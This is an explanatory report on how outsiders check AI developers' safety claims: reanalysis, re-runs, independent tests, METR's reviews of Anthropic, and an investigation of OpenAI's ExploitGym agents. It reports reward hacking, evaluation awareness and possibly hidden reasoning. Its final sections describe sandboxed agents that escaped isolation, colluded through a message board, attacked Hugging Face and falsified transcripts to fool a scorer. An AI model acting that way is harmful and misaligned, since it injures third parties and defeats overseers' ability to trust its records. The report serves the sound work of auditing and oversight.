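# Reanalyzing developer data versus generating independent test evidence

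## Two ways to check a developer's safety claim

Reanalysis and independent testing are two ways to check an AI developer's claim that a model is safe. In a reanalysis, the checker examines data the developer has already produced and runs no new tests. In an independent test, someone other than the developer decides what to ask, picks the tasks, runs them and scores the results. Regulators of drugs, food, cars and nuclear power have faced the same choice for decades. It now arises for frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

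Many of these claims take the form "the model cannot do X", and developers rely on them when deciding which safeguards a model needs. A developer names certain dangerous abilities in advance and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which its own rules, or a law, require stronger safeguards. One example in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer can release a model that falls below the threshold with ordinary safeguards, so if the claim is wrong, a dangerous model may go into use without the protection it needs.

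### The choices behind a claim

Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot break into a company's computer network without human help. Its staff made at least ten choices to reach that conclusion.

They began by asking what "cannot break in" meant. It might refer to a beginner typing requests into a chat window or to a criminal group that builds its own software around the model, and the two cases need different tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, tries to start by mapping how the harm would come about. If the feared user is a novice, its paper *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests that the test prompts should reflect a novice's limited experience.

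Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and put filters around them, so a tester who uses the public product may mistake a refusal for an inability. OpenAI reports in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested its models both with and without these protections.

The staff also had to pick tasks. A common format in cybersecurity is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a marker hidden in a target system. These exercises are easy to score, but they may measure skill at puzzles more than skill at attacking real networks. The range of tasks matters too, because UK AISI found that performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a poor result in one is weak evidence about the rest.

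Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget or further training. It can greatly change a test result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI experiment on simulated networks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that had stopped at 10 million tokens would have greatly understated the model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test drew out of a model and the ability a determined user could draw out.

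The number of runs matters because a model can fail a task on one attempt and succeed on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2%, a developer that runs the task ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries fifty times has a 64% chance of at least one. OpenAI therefore recommends that testers consider the expected cost of a successful attempt alongside the success rate.

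A transcript records the model's inputs, outputs, tool use and, where available, written reasoning during one test run. Whether the developer keeps the reasoning can change what a score means. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 questions after leading it to understand that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But according to OpenAI, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning in 52% of these runs, against 0% in the comparison runs. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves, and the scores alone could not have revealed these signs of it.

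A developer may store every transcript but publish only a single percentage. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely judge from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

Scoring, the next step, requires judgment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, which means earning credit through a shortcut in the task or the scorer. Counting only the legitimate successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. METR (2026) reported that its result for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also depended heavily on how it scored the runs.

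The developer's two remaining choices are how to analyze the results and how to word the conclusion. In the analysis, it decides how to combine the scores and whether to compare them with human experts, novices, or an earlier model. In the wording, it decides how much to claim beyond the test results. For example, "the model cannot break in" is a much larger claim than "the model did not break in during fifty attempts at this budget." OpenAI itself advises testers to call a result a lower bound if performance is still improving with more budget.

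The choice of question, tasks, comparison, model version or elicitation can introduce an error into the result before any data exist. This kind of error is called design bias.

### Reanalysis, re-run and independent test

Reanalysis means checking a developer's conclusions using data the developer produced, without running new tests. In an independent test, someone other than the developer chooses the question, the tasks, the elicitation method, and how the test is run and scored. In a re-run, which falls between the two, the checker repeats the developer's own test, either unchanged or with one element changed.

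| Choice | Reanalysis | Re-run | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Developer | Developer | Checker |
| Model version | Developer | Developer, unless this is the element changed | Checker, from the versions available |
| Tasks | Developer | Developer, unless this is the element changed | Checker |
| Elicitation | Developer | Developer, unless this is the element changed | Checker |
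| Runs | Developer | Checker | Checker |
| Records kept | Developer | Checker | Checker |
| Records shared | Developer | Checker, within any confidentiality terms | Checker, within any confidentiality terms |
| Scoring | Checker, if the transcripts are available | Developer's method, applied by the checker | Checker |
| Analysis | Checker | Checker | Checker |
| Wording | Checker | Checker | Checker |

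The two numerical cases above need different kinds of checks. Someone with METR's transcripts of GPT-5.4 could find the reward hacking and correct the estimate without using the model. But a checker cannot learn from transcripts of runs that ended at 10 million tokens how the model would have done with 100 million, and has to run the test again with a larger budget to find out.

Even an independent tester seldom controls the whole test. Before release, the developer supplies the model and decides when testers get it. The developer may also advise on elicitation. OpenAI, for example, asks outside testers of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible if real users will work through Codex, and testers who know the model less well than its developer may need the advice. But a tester who relied only on such guidance would miss whatever the developer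 had overlooked.

### What the checker may see

How much access a checker has is separate from who produced the evidence. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into model access, information about the model, and time. Model access has three levels. Black-box access lets a tester send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access is full access, including the ability to train the model further.

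A tester with only black-box access can still run an independent test by writing new tasks and sending them to a public model. This is technically possible without anyone's permission, though the company's terms of service may restrict it. The test produces the tester's own evidence, but that evidence may be limited. Time can constrain testers more than access does. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

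Conversely, an outside assessor can have broad access and still rely on the developer's data. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the nonprofit extensive non-public data, far more than an ordinary tester sees. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so the public has METR's highest-level conclusions without much of the evidence behind them.

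More access should make either kind of check more accurate. Charnock and colleagues argue that wider access can improve both sensitivity (the chance that a check flags a dangerous model) and specificity (the chance that it passes a model that is not dangerous). They reason that testers with more time and information miss fewer dangerous abilities and are less likely to overstate a model's abilities.

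Brundage and colleagues rank audits on a related scale of four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider this not yet feasible. They place METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach the lowest level. That review checked a developer's own assessment, so their scale does not separate reanalysis from independent testing.

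### The Frontier Model Forum's classification

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include AI developers, calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025). Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how the developer did its own assessment and whether the conclusions hold, from robustness assessments, which apply different methods to the same safety claims. It also describes supplementation, in which outside experts add skills or staff to the developer's team.

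Replication testing is one of three forms of confirmation. The assessor reruns the developer's evaluation, usually concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This can expose coding errors, or a score that shifts when the prompt changes slightly. The assessor needs a near-identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, and both are often hard to get.

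In a methodology review, the assessor considers whether a test measures what the developer says it measures, without running it again. For instance, questions about pathogens might capture the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. This kind of review will miss faults that appear only when the test is running. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had trained the model towards dangerous abilities to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI improved the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations, but it still produced all the evidence itself.

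In a holistic review, the assessor follows the argument from test results to the decision to deploy and looks for gaps in reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The weakness is that documents describe the system its designers intended, which may differ from the working system.

Robustness assessments include open-ended tests with the assessor's own methods and adversarial tests, in which experts try to defeat the safeguards. They can uncover risks the developer never looked for, but they cost more. The Forum also warns that the quality of outside methods varies and that few people have both testing skill and subject knowledge.

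The Forum's distinction between confirmation and robustness differs from the distinction between reanalyzing existing data and generating new data. Replication testing runs the model again and produces new data, while the two forms of review only reanalyze existing data. A third party may therefore have "confirmed" a result without anyone running the model again. A robustness assessment is also not always an independent test, because the Forum allows a developer's own employees to do open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently separate from the team that did the original work.

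The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any critical threshold, and that a model near or past one might also benefit from robustness testing. This is a rough judgement about the value of information, which is the expected loss a check avoids by changing the decision, before subtracting the check's cost. An expensive test is unlikely to change what anyone does about a model that is plainly too weak to be dangerous.

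It is hard to know whether a model is far from the threshold. The estimate usually comes from the developer's own tests, and weak elicitation makes a model look further away than it is. A regulator that followed the Forum's rule using only the developer's figures would be least likely to order new tests where the developer had tested least thoroughly. UK AISI has described a partial solution. The outside tester runs its own quick automated tests, then moves to longer ones, with more manual work and expert attackers, if the results are concerning or surprising. The quick round takes one to two weeks, including the report. UK AISI says it does not yet know how often the quick tests would miss something that the longer ones would catch.

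### Who does the checking

Government institutes, nonprofits and hired firms all do this work. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. METR does both kinds of check, running its own tests and reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. It has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed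 the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. An auditor could fulfil the role by rechecking company data, running new tests, or both.

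Whether a hired auditor counts as a third party is open to dispute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes third-party evaluations from those by the developer (first party) and its contractors (second party). The independence of third-party evaluations benefits from a lack of commercial and contractual ties to the developer. Few current arrangements are free of such ties. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and reviews their publications before release, though some decline payment and it never depends on the result. A paid firm can still run an independent test, as the table defines it, if it makes the choices itself. Its freedom to reach and publish an unwelcome answer depends on its contract and, where a regulator is involved, on legal powers.

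## Rechecking the developer's analysis

Reanalysis is often the quickest check a regulator can make, because the developer already has the underlying data. The regulator obtains it, recomputes the headline figure, repeats the analysis with other reasonable choices, and compares the published wording with the results.

### What to request

A published percentage depends on many decisions, and the checker needs the material behind each one. This includes the results of every run or every respondent's answers, and a list of anything the developer excluded, with the reason and the date of the decision. A run that staff discarded after seeing its result deserves more suspicion than one they discarded under a rule written beforehand. The checker also needs the scoring rules, the exact prompts or questions, and a record of any follow-up, such as a second attempt at a failed task or a message asking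 a respondent to reconsider. Even with this material, missing or altered logs can make the reanalysis wrong, and detecting them takes a different kind of check.

The exact questions matter because similar ones can get very different answers. In METR's (2026) survey about AI tools at work, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported change in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. A developer could honestly present either figure as the gain from AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses a similar ambiguity in a fourfold gain linked to Anthropic's model Mythos. On one reading, AI would help as much as if every technical employee worked four hours for each hour they work now, on everything from coding to meetings. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

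Without the underlying records, a checker has to rely on assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, applied standard economic models to that figure, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion. The published total doesn't show whether the quality of the code changed, but a sample of the merged code would help settle that.

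### Recomputing and varying the result

Using the individual results, the checker tries to reproduce the headline number, paying particular attention to the denominator. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 60 attempts at an attack, and the developer excludes 4 of the successes because the model may have seen the solution during training. The reported success rate falls from 10% to about 4% (2 of 56). The exclusion may be justified, but the checker should see both rates and find out whether the developer looked for faults in the failed runs just as carefully.

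If the checker can reproduce the number, they then change the analysis choices one at a time to see which conclusions still hold. Outsiders have done this with METR's task-length estimates, called time horizons. METR treats each task's human completion time as known, though some of these times are based on a few attempts and others are informed guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data therefore support a claim about the speed of progress better than a claim that a particular model can or cannot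 do ten-hour tasks, which is the kind of claim many capability thresholds depend on.

METR also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) relaxed that assumption using results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

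Some alternatives can't be tried with the available data. For example, more skilled people may have attempted METR's harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical worker. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data needed.

Finally, the checker matches each sentence of the developer's conclusion to the result that supports it and asks whether someone who had seen only that result would have written the sentence. In METR's review of Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6, this comparison exposed an error.

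### The survey behind the Opus 4.6 claim

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to rule anything out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined this evidence. METR received the survey questions and details of the follow-ups, and finished the review about seven weeks after receiving the first documents.

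The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software built around a model). Anthropic reasoned that a model unable to do this job could not automate AI research. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, so it concluded that the model could not automate those either.

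Anthropic summarized the survey by saying, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five of the sixteen had first chosen an answer other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five again and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no.

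Eleven of the sixteen people (69%) gave the lowest answer at first, and fifteen (94%) gave it after the follow-up, but Anthropic's summary implied that all sixteen had. A checker with only the published sentence could not have found the first two counts.

METR wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. In the second, METR dropped only two complaints. One was about the miscount, and the other was that Anthropic had slightly overstated the survey's findings by leaving out the word "modest" when describing the improvements to scaffolding. The complaints about how Anthropic had collected the answers remained, because rewording the report could not fix them.

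| Problem | Can reanalysis correct it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no | Yes | Recount the answers |
| Anthropic omitted "modest" | Yes | Restore the word |
| The lowest answer available was "<50%" | No | Run a new survey with a "<1%" option, or allow any percentage |
| The title and labels may have encouraged low answers | No | Run a new survey with neutral wording |
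| Anthropic recontacted only staff whose answers implied higher risk | Partly, if the checker can read the full exchanges | Follow up with every respondent in the same way |
| Only 16 people answered | No | Survey more people |
| Staff may misjudge what the model can do | No | Test the model |

The coarse answers weaken Anthropic's conclusion most. A respondent who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% would have ticked the same box, so even sixteen careful and honest answers could not show that the risk was very low. The small sample matters less. If Anthropic had picked the sixteen at random and all of them had said no, the 95% upper limit on the share of staff who would have disagreed would be 1 − 0.05<sup>1/16</sup>, or about 17%. Surveying more people would lower that limit, but each answer would still cover any estimate from 0% to 50%.

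METR thought the survey's framing could also have led staff to understate the model's abilities. Anthropic put "ASL 4", its label for a level that requires stricter safeguards, in the title and opened by telling staff that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. The label above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Nobody answered a neutral version, so the size of any effect can't be estimated from the answers. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people it recontacted, but METR saw only summaries of those exchanges.

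METR also doubted that staff could judge the model well, even if the questions were neutral. Its own randomized trials of AI's effect on developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's reports of such effects. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a new model estimated the most it could do.

METR could find some problems just by reading the argument. Ruling out full automation does not rule out danger, because research could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed, without explicit argument, that AI would automate AI research before it automated dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity.

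METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. Anthropic partly persuaded METR by sending more evidence in correspondence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR also relied on two kinds of evidence from outside Anthropic, its own test results and months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating any of the fields in question. Of these two, only the test results could have helped a regulator decide whether to allow a model's release, because a regulator cannot wait for months of public use.

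An earlier METR review had relied on public use in the same way. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 acting against its developer's intentions was very low but not negligible. METR said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Its main concern was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour.

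### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and research spending. By August 2026 the main question was how much AI was speeding up the company's research, at levels well short of replacing its researchers. In its Risk Report that month, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had saturated. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the company's public position that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

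METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to assess the acceleration for themselves. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, interviewed around fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The work was therefore a reanalysis supplemented by interviews.

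The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, including how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so it was not possible to tell from the data which was right.

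A ratio like this depends as much on the earlier period as on the later one. If scores had risen by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the acceleration would be 1.9. With a more typical earlier rate of 13.5 points, it would be only 1.4. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

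Including unreleased models also raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from the released models alone. The unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. This is a good reason to request results for every model a developer has tested, including unreleased ones.

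Overall, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

It was harder to say how much of this was due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. One employee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated these answers as very loose evidence.

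In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tried to reconcile the twelvefold figure with the twofold one. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so to double the overall pace on their own, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find as research advances.

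That is close to what staff reported, but the match depends heavily on assuming equal weights. If labour had a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, the same calculation would require only about three to five times as much labour before the final adjustment. The match is therefore weak support for either figure.

### Comparing the wording with the estimate

The private version of the August Risk Report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was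 compatible with 1.97, but it would lead most readers to imagine a figure further below two.

The gap matters because Anthropic's own rules set a threshold at a twofold speedup. As Cotra describes the rules, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the reason. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

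METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, was more cautious. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Reasonable analyses of the same benchmark data range from 1.1 to 2.9, so recalculation cannot settle whether the true figure is above two.

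The evidence that Anthropic redacted might narrow the range. According to Bot Mutiny, it included intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration were also redacted. METR had access to this material, but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine them. A second team might weigh the evidence differently, but cannot do so without the data. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

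Anthropic also controlled part of the assessment's scope. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, before METR had reached any conclusion on the question.

### Answers taken on trust

Other reviews were less thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Reviewers working this way can find faults in an argument but cannot recompute its figures without the underlying data.

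When a checker lacks the data, it can at least ask the developer to confirm the assumptions its analysis depends on. METR did this when Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotaging the company or its customers in ways that could lead to catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) includes the "assurance checklist" it sent. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for instance, that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability, and that METR knew of every tool or setting that could noticeably raise its performance. Another item concerned the model's written reasoning. If training had penalized the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, it might have learned to leave them out, and a clean transcript would be less reassuring.

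Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could not have found this factual error from the report alone. The whole review process reduced METR's list from 6 significant and 17 minor problems to 3 significant and 9 minor ones, though some of the final problems were new.

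METR also tried to verify the checklist by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4, although these helped justify its view of what the model could do. METR acknowledged that it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith for many claims, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

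## Checking whether the records are complete and authentic

If a developer has lost the transcripts of its model's successful runs, a checker can do the calculation correctly and still get the wrong success rate. Records are complete if they cover everything relevant that happened, and authentic if they show it as it happened. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR took much of this on trust. A checker with enough time and access can instead test completeness and authenticity by asking how the developer selected the data, tracing a random sample from a second source, looking for gaps, obtaining formal statements from the developer, and inspecting the originals on site.

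### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that work through a task using tools) on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were involved, and announced it the next day.

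OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, to examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigation, which included six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The investigators read transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the unreleased model that ran about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too. Nobody could re-run the events to see whether they would happen again, so the findings depended on the records.

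### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set. On their next visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI staff had assembled the transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities the agents had used.

Selecting agents with search terms is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but the resulting set is a poor basis for general claims. Attackers will be overrepresented, so the share of agents that joined the attack will look too high. Agents that helped in ways the search terms did not cover may be missing.

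On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for wider datasets. They also offered to proceed with the data they had, if they could describe the gaps clearly in their report. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data because collecting everything would have taken much longer. It reversed that decision after the investigators' second visit, by which time both sides had estimated how much was missing.

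For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for every transcript containing the message board's address. The search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. The new rule did not require anyone to judge what counted as an intrusion, and it was simple enough for an outsider to criticize it or ask someone else to repeat the search.

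The investigators also checked the entries that OpenAI had filtered out of the message board. The storage area the agents used held about 20 million entries, and OpenAI gave the investigators the 1.2 million that began with the prefix the agents put on their messages. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. A random sample is usually enough for this kind of check.

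### Tracing messages back to transcripts

The investigators used the message board as a second source. An agent had written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should show each one being written. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the author of each.

The investigators first ran this check on the second visit, using the roughly 285 transcripts they had at the time. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced six. Because a sample of fifteen is small (six out of fifteen gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16% to 68%), OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and, after allowing for missed matches, estimated that the transcripts the investigators had been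 using to describe the attack covered roughly 30% of the activity.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI selected them | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Signs of intrusion | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Signs of intrusion | About 30% of activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The earlier set, plus every transcript containing the board's address | Just over 90% of activity on the board |

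With the larger set, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 newly sampled messages. They attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action, and could not identify the author of the remaining one. (Their detailed breakdown lists seven messages in the second group, for a total of 101, so one of the counts is slightly off.) Some of the six came after the agent's transcript broke off, and others came from work missing from the record because the agent's environment had reset.

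Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is a reasonable best estimate but slightly stronger than the sample alone can support, because one failure in 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to almost 100%. The interval for the 93 exact matches is about 86% to 97%.

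A regulator can calculate the sample size it needs using the formula for repeated attempts at a task, with the share of missing records in place of the success rate. If 5% of records are missing, tracing 60 random entries from the second source gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But if a developer had removed only one run in a thousand, a sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. Random tracing is therefore good at finding careless or wholesale omissions but can easily miss a few well-chosen deletions, which could matter a great deal if the claim is that a model never succeeded.

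The method also depends on what the second source covers. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have appeared in neither the sample nor the transcripts. The investigators searched the transcripts for signs of other channels and found several, including outside file-sharing services. They judged that these carried a small minority of the communication. For an ordinary capability test, a regulator could compare the transcripts with the list of jobs the developer's computers launched, or with its computing bills. Staff keep these records for other purposes, so they have less reason to alter them.

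### Gaps inside a transcript

Most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. To check the tracing, the investigators separately estimated the loss from resets. Their first estimate was 7.5% of the agents' running time after the agents found the board. The investigators thought this was too high and settled on 3–4%, which fits the tracing results. OpenAI redacted the investigators' reasons for the correction, so readers cannot check it.

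The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, which made it hard to work out who had done what first. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent learned the time, for instance by checking a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but this makes the method look more accurate than it was, because known times tend to cluster. Where they were sparse, an estimate could be hours off. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes.

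### Records the agents had falsified

The agents deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, a little over 7%. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' written reasoning was about fooling that scorer, not people.

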